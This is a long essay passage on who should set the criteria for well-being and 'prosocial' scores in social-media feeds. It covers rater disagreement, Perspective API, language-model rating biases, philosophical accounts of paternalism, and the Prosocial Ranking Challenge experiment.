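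The field has also given a precise number more authority than it deserved. Fredrickson and Losada claimed in 2005 that people flourish when their positive emotions outnumber their negative ones by at least about 2.9 to 1, a threshold they took from equations used to model fluids. Brown, Sokal and Friedman showed in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking* (2013) that the equations had no valid application to emotions, and the journal withdrew that part of the work. The error had stood for eight years until critics from outside the field's usual circle exposed it, but they too relied on expertise, in their case mathematical.

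Another criticism, made by Christopher and Hickinbottom in *Positive Psychology, Ethnocentrism, and the Disguised Ideology of Individualism* (2008), is that the field treats a Western idea of the separate, self-directed person as if it were human nature. The field's main answer is the catalogue of 24 character strengths, for which Peterson and Seligman set out to find traits that people value nearly everywhere. In *Shared Virtue* (2005), they and Dahlsgaard compared influential texts from Chinese, South Asian and Western traditions and found six broad, recurring virtues: wisdom, courage, humanity, justice, temperance and transcendence.

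In *From the Equator to the North Pole* (2006), Biswas-Diener asked 123 Maasai in Kenya, 71 Inughuit in northern Greenland and 519 students in Illinois about character strengths. He found high agreement that the strengths exist and are desirable, but the groups differed over how important some of them were, such as modesty.

This is evidence against the charge that the list is merely American, but it is weaker support for a score, because the names of the strengths are thick concepts. Almost anyone who understands the word "bravery" will agree that bravery is good, since the word includes praise. They can still disagree about which acts are brave, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that societies may understand courage so differently that they have distinct concepts of it. A better test for a feed would show the same posts to people from several cultures. Some might call the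 daughter's post about the hospital brave, and others might call it a failure of self-control. Bravery and self-control are both in the catalogue, and universal approval of each would not settle how to weigh one against the other.

### Whether anyone is an expert on values

Experts might answer that they are better at weighing such things. John Stuart Mill thought that "competent judges" who had experienced two kinds of pleasure were better placed to compare them. By analogy, someone who has spent years moderating both civil and furious discussions may have a better idea of what each is worth than someone who knows only one. Peter Singer argued more broadly in *Moral Experts* (1972) that a person who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has time to gather the facts and think, should reach sound conclusions more often than a person without these advantages.

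In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath explained why moral experts are hard to identify. We can check a weather forecaster's record by looking out of the window, but we have no comparable way to check a moral judgement without relying on moral judgements of our own. Two psychologists who disagree about whether anger at an injustice is worth the distress can't run an experiment to find out which of them has the better record. Moral experts may still exist, but a platform can't pick them out by their results, and a doctorate in well-being research is at best indirect evidence of moral expertise.

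Alexandrova's example of the orphans suggests the more modest view that knowing the consequences of something improves a person's judgement of it without making that judgement final. A researcher who has followed people through months of online abuse probably understands better than most how bad it is, but may know nothing about what it is like to have no way of fighting back except an angry post.

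### Why knowing best would not be enough

The philosopher David Estlund is willing to grant that some people know better than others what should be done. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), Estlund argues that this leaves open who should rule. He calls the leap from one to the other the expert/boss fallacy, and sums up his objection in Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Set out in steps, his reasoning is as follows:

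1. Suppose that some people do know best what should be done.
2. Authority follows only if some further principle connects knowledge to authority.
3. The obvious principle is that whoever in fact knows best may rule. But then, if Catholic doctrine happened to be true, Catholics could rule over everyone who reasonably doubted it.
4. A more plausible principle is that knowledge gives authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to know.
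5. No group's claim to superior political knowledge is likely to pass that test.

Estlund presents the last step as a conjecture. He reasons that educated people may share biases that outweigh the benefit of their education. Researchers can correct for the biases they know about, such as those of race, class or religion, but it would not be unreasonable to suspect that there are other biases.

Estlund argues that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, so patients' deference to doctors doesn't show that expertise alone confers authority. A user who switches on a constructiveness score has given similar consent, but a user whose feed changes because a company hired psychologists has not. A platform needs less justification than a state because feeds don't imprison anyone, but hiring people who know about well-being still doesn't explain why they should decide for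 users.

Caplan replied in Cato Unbound that "because I know best" seems a better answer than "because there are more of us". In *On Bosses* (2006), published there too, Estlund accepts that majorities also boss people and that some bosses are legitimate, but he does not defend democracy on numbers alone. He points out that if only fairness mattered, we could replace elections with a coin toss. He argues that democratic procedures have authority partly because they tend to produce better decisions than chance would, and in a way that people with different views can recognise. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is mistaken, but it would not if juries ignored evidence.

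Other philosophers doubt that the test in step 4 is fair. Thomas Mulligan argues that it would rule out democracy as well as rule by experts, since reasonable people can object to any arrangement. This is a serious problem for Estlund's positive theory, and anyone who wants to justify a criterion to people with different values also faces it. But it doesn't justify inferring authority from knowledge, because if no arrangement passes the test, rule by experts fails along with the others.

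A separate argument in *Authority and Expertise* is that experts have a claim on our obedience when following them is easier than assessing the reasons ourselves, as it usually is with a surgeon. Many readers can judge the tone and usefulness of a single comment about as easily as they can judge whether to trust the score beside it. But they can't assess the millions of posts a feed chooses from, so some delegation is unavoidable. This is a good reason to let experts apply a criterion at scale, but it gives them no special claim to choose the criterion.

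### Making the measure with the people it measures

Alexandrova and Fabian describe three ways to handle a thick concept. Researchers can strip out the evaluation and treat the word as a technical term, make the value judgement themselves, or make it through a legitimate process that includes the people affected. Either of the first two may be enough when the work is far from any application or the result holds under every definition. For measures that will change people's lives, they favour coproduction, in which researchers share the power to define and measure a concept with the people who will live with the results.

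Researchers worked with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity that wanted to measure "thriving" among people in financial hardship. They began with a survey, which drew 1,550 responses. A working group of people who had known sudden hardship, charity staff and academics then held 23 interviews with one another and debated the themes that emerged. At a workshop, twelve more people with experience of hardship examined the resulting theory and mostly asked for changes to its language. A second survey asked the charity's users to endorse the result. The project paid its lay partners for their time.

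The charity knew of problems with the academics' standard measures. Some questionnaires were too burdensome for people desperate for help, and questions about subjective well-being barely captured the difference the charity made. Similarly, a platform's users might be able to tell researchers when a "positive" score penalizes people for reporting bad news. But the project had not yet produced a fully validated scale when Alexandrova and Fabian wrote about it, and they concede that coproduction may not suit large and varied populations, such as the users of most platforms. They also warn that participation can become public relations.

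Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, raises a deeper objection based on the history of earthquake measurement. Early scales ranked earthquakes partly by effects such as "general panic", and nobody could say whether the step from level 3 to level 5 was as large as the step from 7 to 9. Seismologists developed truly quantitative measures by following physical theory and setting aside what mattered to the public. If sound measurement generally requires this, it may not be possible to build a separate sound scale for each community's values.

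The objection is fair against anyone who expects a vote to produce a unit of measurement. But it applies equally to scores that experts design alone because, as Ohnesorge points out, whether well-being is a quantity at all remains disputed. Wu and Zhao average their Expert Scores, which assumes that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 7 to 8, but they offer no evidence for this. Until constructiveness can be measured the way earthquakes can, a platform can't defend the experts' choice of values by pointing to the precision of the number.

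### What experts can decide

There is still a strong case for giving experts a large role. They know how to test whether a measure gives similar results on different days and whether it tracks what it is meant to track. A criterion that users drew up quickly would probably fail both tests. Experts can also find effects that no individual user could see, and keep to a standard when a crowd would not. In Wu and Zhao's study, seeing popularity scores drew participants towards the more popular comments. If a platform let users vote on which content is good while showing them the likes, their votes might largely reproduce those likes.

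Researchers, however, are also influenced by their peers. Alexandrova observes that they often choose measures of well-being out of convenience, personal preference or the habits of their discipline. Independence from likes is valuable when it lets experts follow the evidence, but it does not help where evidence is lacking.

Experts should have the last word on whether a score is reliable, how it affects people and whether it achieves its stated purpose. They can rule out some criteria, such as a "calming" score that turned out to make readers more hostile. They can also identify the posts that get the same verdict under every plausible theory, which may be a large share of the total. For the post about the hospital, they could tell a platform that ranking it lower would spare a hundred people an evening's anger and keep ten away from the board meeting, but they know no better than the rest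 of us whether that is a good exchange.

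## How the people and models that rate posts shape the score

Even if every user of a platform agreed that its feed should reward compassion, somebody would still have to judge how compassionate each post is, and people who share a criterion can read the same post very differently. The choice of raters, and of what to do when they disagree, can change a score as much as rewriting the criterion.

### What people see in the same post

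In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) measured how far people agree about the values that posts express. They used Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which also supplied the list that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues applied to X's feed. Schwartz looked for goals that people in every society would recognize as guiding their lives, though each person ranks them differently. The 1992 version had ten values and drew on questionnaires from 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries.

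The current version has 19 values arranged in a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Stimulation and independent thought are opposite tradition and security, and achievement and dominance are opposite caring and tolerance. A post that urges graduates to turn down a steady job and go travelling expresses stimulation and, to some degree, goes against security.

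The posts came from the X feeds of 281 Americans. A panel of 1,079 American raters scored 30 posts each, producing 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts, typically with six raters per post. After some training and a short test, they rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. They didn't have to judge whether a post was good, which removed one large source of disagreement.

The raters still disagreed a great deal. Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" saw concern for equality in it and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some read the post as a reminder to be humble about what we can know of other people, while others barely saw that in it.

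The table gives the average rank correlation between one person's ratings of a post and various alternatives. A correlation of 1 means both put the 19 values in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| One person's ratings compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, off the shelf | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
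| GPT-4o trained on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| A model fitted to that person | 0.334 |

These figures understate how much raters agree. Most posts express few of the 19 values. If two raters each mark only one value and choose different ones, their correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree that the other 17 are absent. Epstein and colleagues call the measure extremely conservative and use it only for comparisons.

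On the scale from 0 to 6, an individual's rating differed from the consensus on the same post by an average of 1.11 points. For caring, the value closest to compassion, the average difference was 1.62 points.

Raters disagree partly because of their own values. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and societal security, how strongly a rater held the value predicted how readily they saw it in posts. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see humility and hedonism. Two platforms that recruit different kinds of raters will therefore find different amounts of some values in the same posts.

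### Fitting a model to each reader

The model in the table's last row takes these differences into account. Epstein and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They trained GPT-4o on the 600 posts with the highest agreement out of 1,000, so that it predicted the consensus.
2. They had 51 people rate the same 30 posts, and picked out 25 questions that best captured how those people differed. Each question asks how far a particular post reflects a particular value.
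3. They put the 25 questions to everyone in the main study.
4. For each value, they trained a statistical model to predict a person's rating from the consensus prediction and that person's 25 answers.

People's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.334 with this model's predictions, compared with 0.201 with another person's ratings and 0.260 with the consensus of the other raters. The correlation with the model was 66% higher than with another person and 28% higher than with the consensus, but this doesn't mean that the model was right 66% more often.

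Most of the improvement over the off-the-shelf model came from training on the consensus, which raised the correlation by 0.129. Adding the personal answers raised it by another 0.040. The model was tested on new posts, but it had already trained on other ratings by the same participants, so it is still unclear how well it would work for a newcomer who had only answered the 25 questions.

Even so, the result matters for any feed that lets users weight the Schwartz values. If the feed ignores it, someone who asks for more caring may get posts that only other people see as expressing caring.

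### One post, three scores

Most platforms that use an expert score give each post a single number, so they need a rule for combining raters' scores. In a hypothetical example, ten people rate this comment for compassion from 0 to 10: "She does all her own shopping in that wheelchair and never stops smiling. Puts my problems in perspective!" The seven who don't use wheelchairs find it warm and give it 8. The three who do have heard such remarks many times, find it condescending and give it 1.

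| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (7 × 8 + 3 × 1) / 10 | 5.9 |
| Majority | The rating most people gave | 8 |
| Wheelchair users' reading | The rating all three gave | 1 |

If the platform promotes comments that score 6 or more, it promotes this one only under the majority rule. The average matches no rater's opinion, and it would be the same if all ten had found the comment moderately compassionate.

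The disagreement may not appear in the ratings. If one person in a hundred uses a wheelchair and the platform picks six raters at random, about 94% of panels will include no wheelchair user. Every rater on those panels would give the comment an 8, and the platform could report perfect agreement.

There is a good case for giving the three wheelchair users' reading extra weight, because they know what it is like to receive such remarks. But a general rule of deferring to the people a post is about would let a mayor's staff decide whether criticism of the mayor was respectful. Whoever writes the rule for combining ratings has to judge whether a group has relevant knowledge or, like the staff, mainly an interest in the result.

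### Who rated the examples for Jigsaw's attributes

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, runs Perspective API, a free service that scores any text a website or researcher sends it. It is best known for measuring toxicity, but Jigsaw later added seven attributes, most of them for desirable qualities, including compassion, curiosity and reasoning, according to Ben's Bites' *Google's Jigsaw expands Perspective API*.

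*Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) defines compassion, curiosity and reasoning. A compassionate comment identifies with other people's feelings or shows concern or support for them. A curious comment tries to clarify something, or asks follow-up questions, to understand a person or topic better. A comment shows reasoning if it makes specific or well-reasoned points to understand the topic more fully, "without disrespect or provocation". Because this definition requires courtesy, a comment with excellent evidence and one insult would not qualify.

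The definitions leave much to the rater's judgment. In one of the paper's examples of curiosity, the writer asks whether France is sexist because Marine Le Pen lost an election, then asks, "What if her gender had nothing to do with it". A rater could read this as a sincere question or as an argument phrased as a question.

The researchers, some of whom were Jigsaw staff, hired two groups of four people through an American staffing agency to rate 11,973 comments from news sites. The raters discussed the definitions during training and met weekly to go over hard cases. They worked 17 hours a week for ten weeks, starting at $15 an hour. They had to rate at least 30 comments an hour on six attributes, which allowed an average of 20 seconds for each judgement.

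Seven of the raters answered a survey about themselves. All seven lived in the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area and had a university degree. Three described themselves as very liberal, three as slightly liberal, and one preferred not to say. (The paper's main text lists only one as left of centre, but it also lists nobody at the centre or to the right.) One rater admitted that it was "very difficult to remain unbiased" about far-right politics.

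The discussions appear to have raised agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.625 for curiosity, compared with 0.193 in an earlier set of comments that crowd workers had rated separately. For compassion, it was 0.442 compared with 0.217. The two sets contained different comments, so the method may not account for the whole difference. As with Jia and colleagues' two annotators, higher agreement doesn't show that the ratings were better. Discussion helps people notice what they missed, but it also helps a politically similar group settle on its own interpretation.

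The researchers released these ratings as a public benchmark and do not say that Jigsaw trained its live attributes on them. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024) describes how some earlier, experimental Jigsaw models were trained. Three to ten crowd workers judged whether each comment had an attribute, and the share who said it did became the comment's label. The comment about the wheelchair would get 0.7 for compassion if the seven said it was compassionate and the three said it wasn't. A comment that all ten found faintly compassionate would get 1. The label therefore measures how many people see compassion in a comment rather than how much they see, and a feed that ranks by it will put the faintly compassionate comment above the one about the wheelchair.

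The service is still running in early December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will close on 31 December, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Websites that rank comments with its attributes will need another rater, which may score the same comments differently.

A model that rates posts can also change without an announcement. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied Jigsaw's Perspective API. Jigsaw retrained its toxicity model without publishing a log of the changes. When other researchers used a later version to rescore the same large collection of prompts, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Jigsaw's public definition also described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable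 *and* likely to make people leave a discussion, but its instructions let raters apply the label if either was true.

### How language models lean as raters

A platform that wants to score millions of posts will probably use a language model. Several studies have found that models' ratings depend on things other than the text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on contested topics. Each model rated every statement ten times, each time with a different description of the author or none, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

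When the researchers gave no author, the models mostly agreed with the statements and with one another. When they attributed the same statements to "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. It fell most in the Chinese model, DeepSeek Reasoner, by about 6% overall and 24% on international politics. DeepSeek rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. On the war in Gaza, however, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people and slightly less with those attributed to Americans.

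These models date from early 2025 or before, and agreeing with a statement is different from rating its compassion. But any platform could run the same check on its own rater. It could also hide authors' identities from the model, though that can cause other errors. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective, which was given only the text, penalized members of minority groups for using slurs that those groups have reclaimed. A rater needs to know who wrote such a post to read it correctly, but the same information skewed DeepSeek's judgments.

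Instructions can also tilt a model politically. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models left-wing or right-wing personas and had them look for hate speech against political groups. A small model flagged more content with a left-wing persona, whichever side the content attacked. Two larger models became more sensitive to attacks on their assigned side. These results show how easily a persona can steer a model, but they don't show which way it leans by default. Wu and Zhao's instruction to act as an expert in positive psychology is also a persona, so it may have influenced more than the model's knowledge of psychology.

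Other distortions are not partisan. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports tests of three models on six labelling tasks. Some of the models avoided harmful labels and others applied them too often, but when labelling a text's political stance, all three softened strong judgements towards neutral. Such a model could give similar scores to a fierce condemnation and a mild reservation.

### Experts, models and the public on news sources

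News outlets are a useful test of political lean because experts, models and ordinary people have all rated them. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compared three models' credibility ratings of 27 American outlets with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and with a public survey about trust.

| Rank correlation with | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | All respondents |
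|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three models | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.36 to 0.44 | −0.05 to 0.14 | −0.24 to −0.01 | 0.08 to 0.26 |
| Experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 | 0.70 |

The models' ratings were far closer to the experts' than to those of any part of the public, and closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that the models' apparent left-wing bias may come from their closeness to experts. That may well be right, but it leaves open whether the experts themselves are biased. Experts could disagree with Republicans because Republicans trust outlets that make more errors, or because experts judge conservative outlets more harshly for the same errors, and the correlations would look the same in either case.

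The sample is also small, and the experts' negative correlation with Republicans was not statistically significant. Explanations from two of the three models sometimes mentioned rating websites, so the models' ratings may partly repeat ones in their training data. The models' ratings also matched the experts' on 20 German outlets, but without a consistent lean to the left. Llama's ratings were closer to those of respondents on the liberal right than to those of respondents on the liberal left.

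Lay people can do this task well when the group is politically balanced. In a study by Pennycook and Rand, which Nieman Lab covered, both lay people and eight professional fact-checkers trusted mainstream outlets more than hyperpartisan or fake news sites. When the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the lay people's ratings correlated at 0.90 with the fact-checkers'.

This result can be reconciled with the −0.47 for Republicans, because a balanced crowd's ratings can correlate highly with the experts' even when a large group within the crowd disagrees with them. In the last column of the table, the correlation for all respondents together is 0.70. The choice of outlets probably matters as well, because agreeing on how to rank two national newspapers is harder than agreeing that a fake news site is less trustworthy than either.

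Familiarity also partly explained the crowd's accuracy in Pennycook and Rand's study. When the researchers left out ratings by people who had not heard of an outlet, the crowd became much worse at telling good sources from bad. People seem to distrust outlets they don't know, which is a sensible way to avoid fake sites but would also penalize an honest newspaper that started last month.

A crowd balanced by party could still protect a credibility score against the charge that one party's sympathizers wrote it. A match between crowd and experts would be weaker evidence for compassion or constructiveness scores, because nobody can check either quality against a record of published errors. Balancing a crowd by party also doesn't balance it in other ways, which would matter to the three wheelchair users.

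### When disagreement is worth keeping

People who build datasets usually treat disagreement among raters as error. They assume that each post has a correct label, that individual raters sometimes miss it, and that averaging enough ratings reveals it. Some evidence supports this. In Epstein and colleagues' study, the consensus predicted an individual's ratings better than another individual's ratings did. Some of Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' raters misread comments because they knew little about Canadian politics or Catholic teaching, and no one would want to preserve those misreadings.

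The opposing view, which Epstein and colleagues call perspectivism, is that many posts have no single correct label and that researchers should measure the variation. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues observe in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* that many disagreements, especially on political subjects, arise because raters hold opposing values or beliefs. Answers to 25 questions about a person help predict that person's ratings of other posts, so disagreement is not only random error. But a predictable difference can still be a mistake, as when someone who never notices sarcasm consistently misreads it.

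A better test is whether the raters still disagree after learning what they missed. Suppose the three wheelchair users explain their ratings to the other seven. Some of the seven may realize they overlooked the condescension and lower their scores, which would mean their first ratings were errors. Others may understand the point but still think a kind intention is enough for compassion. They disagree with the three about what compassion is, and adding more raters won't resolve that disagreement.

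Pandita and colleagues study an easier way to tell whether a rater disagrees with another group's reading of a post or has overlooked it: asking raters how they think other people would rate the same post. A rater who gives the comment an 8 but correctly predicts that wheelchair users will give it a 1 has not overlooked their reading, while a rater who expects everyone to give it an 8 probably has.

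When raters still disagree, a platform could publish the spread of ratings beside the score, or leave the score out of the ranking whenever raters split into camps. Leaving it out would avoid imposing one camp's reading on the other. But raters are especially likely to split over politics, so the score would often go unused in the arguments it was meant to improve.

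## When scoring content for people's own good is paternalistic

Even if every rater agrees, correctly, that a post is bad for its readers' well-being, a reader might object that what they read is none of the platform's business. Whether this charge of paternalism is fair depends on what the platform does with the score and whom it is trying to help.

### What makes an act paternalistic

Many discussions start from a definition by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002). One person acts paternalistically towards another by doing something that meets three conditions:

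1. It interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented to it.
3. The first person does it only because they believe it will improve the other's welfare, or in some way promote their interests, values or good.

People who don't know what someone is doing to them have not consented to it, so an act can be paternalistic even if nobody objects. It is harder to say what counts as interference. Lying does, and so does withholding information the person has a right to. But Dworkin is unsure about a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, to use in the first child's interests. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it is unclear what freedom the father has taken away.

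Jonathan Quong argues in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) that people act paternalistically when they try to benefit someone because they doubt that person's ability to advance their own interests. Acting on that doubt treats an adult as less than a free and equal citizen, which Quong considers wrong even when it removes no options. A platform that scores content out of such doubt could therefore wrong its users while leaving them free to read whatever they like.

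Critics reply that everyone makes mistakes about their own good, and that a well-founded belief about someone's mistake can hardly wrong them. You can think that a friend drinks too much and still regard the friend as your equal. Volberg (2015) adds in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing* that Quong's account makes impossible demands if paternalism is always wrong to some degree and we have a duty to reduce wrongdoing. The worry is more convincing when it concerns social standing. If a platform turned on a calming filter only for users without a degree, other people might well look down on those users.

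Quong also rejects two older arguments against paternalism: that people are the best judges of their own good, and that interference damages their autonomy. Sládeček (2024) defends limited forms of both in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?* Sládeček suggests that a person's own judgement should be decisive in particular situations. Choosing what to read after work seems a good candidate, since the reader knows best what they hope to get out of it.

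### Four ways to calm one reader's feed

Tom spends an hour most nights reading furious threads about the owners of his football club. The platform's researchers give the threads 2 out of 10 for well-being, and the platform's only motive is to spare him the misery. The table applies Dworkin's first two conditions and Quong's account to four things the platform could do.

| What the platform does | Does it interfere with Tom's choices? | Has Tom consented? | Does it imply that he manages his life badly? |
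|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the score beside each thread | No, if the label is honest | No | Not necessarily |
| Moves the threads down without telling him | Probably | No | Yes |
| Turns on a "calmer feed" for everyone, with a switch to turn it off | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Offers the calmer feed, and Tom turns it on | No | Yes | No |

People do not normally consider it paternalistic to give someone information. Telling Tom that the threads scored badly implies only that he may not know it. But the information has to be honest. A platform that labelled a score from GPT-4o an "Expert Score", as Wu and Zhao did, would be steering its users with a false belief.

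A platform that secretly moves the football threads down might compare itself to the father in Dworkin's example, since Tom never had a claim to see those threads first and can still search for them. The comparison fails if the platform has told Tom that his feed shows what interests him most, because he will then assume that nobody is arguing about football tonight. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more broadly, to include interference with a person's decision-making and acts that are merely indifferent to the person's values. By that definition, the secret reordering is paternalistic even if the platform has promised Tom nothing.

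When Tom asks for the calmer feed himself, the company is not being paternalistic, provided he gets what he asked for. His consent covers the criterion as the company described it to him. If the company later retrains its model and the scores change, as Jigsaw's did, he has not agreed to the new version.

Quong also objects that general policies ignore differences between individuals. The threads get the same score of 2 for every reader, though they may be the best part of Tom's day. But to tailor scores to each user, the platform would have to study their moods and decide who can cope with an argument, and many people would find that more insulting.

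A platform that ranks the threads first because Tom can't stop reading them assumes he has just as little self-control. Its ranking isn't paternalistic, but only because the platform isn't trying to help him.

### Nudges and users' own judgement

The calmer feed with an off switch is what the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call a nudge. A nudge makes people more likely to choose one option without ruling out the others or making them much more costly. Their examples include enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out and putting healthy food at eye level in a school cafeteria.

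Thaler and Sunstein argue that no arrangement of options is neutral, as Bernstein and colleagues do about feeds. They say a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves", which means it should serve goals people already have. They also reject methods that nobody could openly defend, such as subliminal messages. A platform that made a calmer feed the default could meet this last requirement by telling users, and the default would probably still work.

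Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch objected in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that people can lose some control over their own deliberation even when they have other options. Many nudges work because people are inattentive or slow to change a setting, not because the nudge gives them a reason. The designer of such a nudge takes some of that control. Hausman and Welch accept that something will always influence how people choose, but think it matters whether another person designs that influence to get a particular result.

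Default feed settings are open to the objection that they are paternalistic. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, an experiment with alternative feeds, states that the organisers want to find good defaults because "most people won't use controls". That is a sensible reason to care about defaults, but if few users change a setting, leaving it on is poor evidence that they accept it.

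The standard "as judged by themselves" is also harder to meet than it looks. Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalism, which interferes with the means people choose when those would defeat their own ends, from strong paternalism, which overrides the ends. If Tom wants calm evenings but keeps reading until midnight, the calmer default helps him get what he wants. If he thinks a loyal supporter ought to be angry with the owners, the default works against his own ends. From the hour he spends reading, the platform can't tell which is true. It could let him try both feeds, explain the difference, and ask which he would keep.

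### Steering people towards the truth

Some philosophers think that interference is easier to justify when it gives people more accurate beliefs. In 1991, Alvin Goldman introduced the term epistemic paternalism for cases in which someone uses their own judgement, rather than the audience's, to control what the audience hears and so help it reach the truth. One of his main examples is a judge who withholds some evidence from a jury because jurors would give it too much weight. In *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013), Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argued that such interference can be justified, but only if the evidence makes it highly likely that everyone affected will end up with better beliefs.

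One objection is that adults are entitled to make up their own minds, even badly. Another is that whoever controls the information may be wrong, and the audience is in a poor position to notice. The comparison with juries is also misleading. A judge excludes evidence largely to protect the defendant, who could go to prison if the jurors are wrong, whereas Tom's mistakes about his football club mostly affect him.

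Even if the defence succeeds, it covers only scores that might bring readers closer to the truth, such as a credibility score for news. It doesn't cover a compassion score, because seeing more compassionate posts need not make a reader's beliefs more accurate.

### Criteria that protect other people

Dworkin's third condition means that much of what platforms might want to do with a score is not paternalistic. If a platform moves a threat against a councillor down the feed, it does so to protect the councillor, whether or not readers would have enjoyed the threat. Preventing people from harming others also needs a justification, but a different one from preventing them from harming themselves.

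The person a rule restricts may also be different from the person it protects. Dworkin compares two rules for manufacturers. A ban on making cigarettes would be paternalistic because it protects smokers who know and accept the risk, while a ban on polluting the air would not be, because the people who breathe the air never agreed to the pollution. If a platform moves down the daughter's angry post about the hospital to spare willing readers an unpleasant evening, it acts like the cigarette ban, limiting her audience for the readers' own good. Moving down a post that reveals a stranger's address is more like the pollution ban, because the stranger never agreed to the exposure.

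Scoring content for well-being mainly serves the user, while scoring it to reduce hostility towards political opponents mainly serves those opponents, and perhaps the country. Users who call the second criterion paternalistic are mistaken, because it is not mainly for their own good. The platform still has to show that hostility does harm, that its score reduces the harm, and that the benefit is worth what users give up. It also has to answer critics who think calming political conflict helps whoever already holds power.

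Platforms will often claim both benefits at once. One way to tell which is the real reason for the score is to ask whether the platform would keep it after learning that its users were no better off. A large field experiment has since found almost exactly that lack of benefit to users.

### An experiment with five algorithms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report on 9,386 people in the United States who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer. The participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds on all three platforms. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned each person either to a control group, which kept the platforms' own ranking, or to one of five algorithms:

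- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that did well on six of Jigsaw's positive attributes, such as compassion. Jigsaw calls these bridging attributes, though they measure how someone writes and not whether opposed groups approve.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also moved down content that scored high on insults, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar qualities.
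- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradict stereotypes of the two parties, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 news outlets that two rating organisations consider reliable, up to 15% of the feed.

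The last three came from a competition judged by 15 academics, including Michael Bernstein, who had asked in a commentary who gets to decide which values a feed includes. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the criteria were scientific merit, technical requirements and "desirability", meaning whether the proposed change seemed like a good idea. The core team chose the two algorithms that were based on Jigsaw's attributes, and Jigsaw paid for part of that work. Experts therefore decided at every stage what would count as an improvement.

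The participants agreed to take part. In the recruitment message, the researchers said they were trying to improve the user experience and would "make small changes to which content you see on social media". The participants didn't know which algorithm they had, but they had accepted changes of this general kind, so the experiment was not paternalistic by Dworkin's definition. A platform that gave everyone one of these feeds by default would not have that consent.

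### What changed and for whom

The researchers surveyed participants when they joined, just before the election, and again just before the inauguration in January. By the last survey, which 3,739 people completed, most participants had used their new feeds for three or four months, because three of the algorithms started only in October.

The main outcome was affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. The researchers measured experience with four questions about each platform: whether people had made a meaningful connection there, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. They measured well-being with a standard questionnaire about mood, energy and interest in life. The table shows changes relative to the control group, in standard deviations. A dagger marks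 results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | Affective polarization | Reported experience | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five together | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.003 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | 0.003 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | 0.013 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
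| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.016 |

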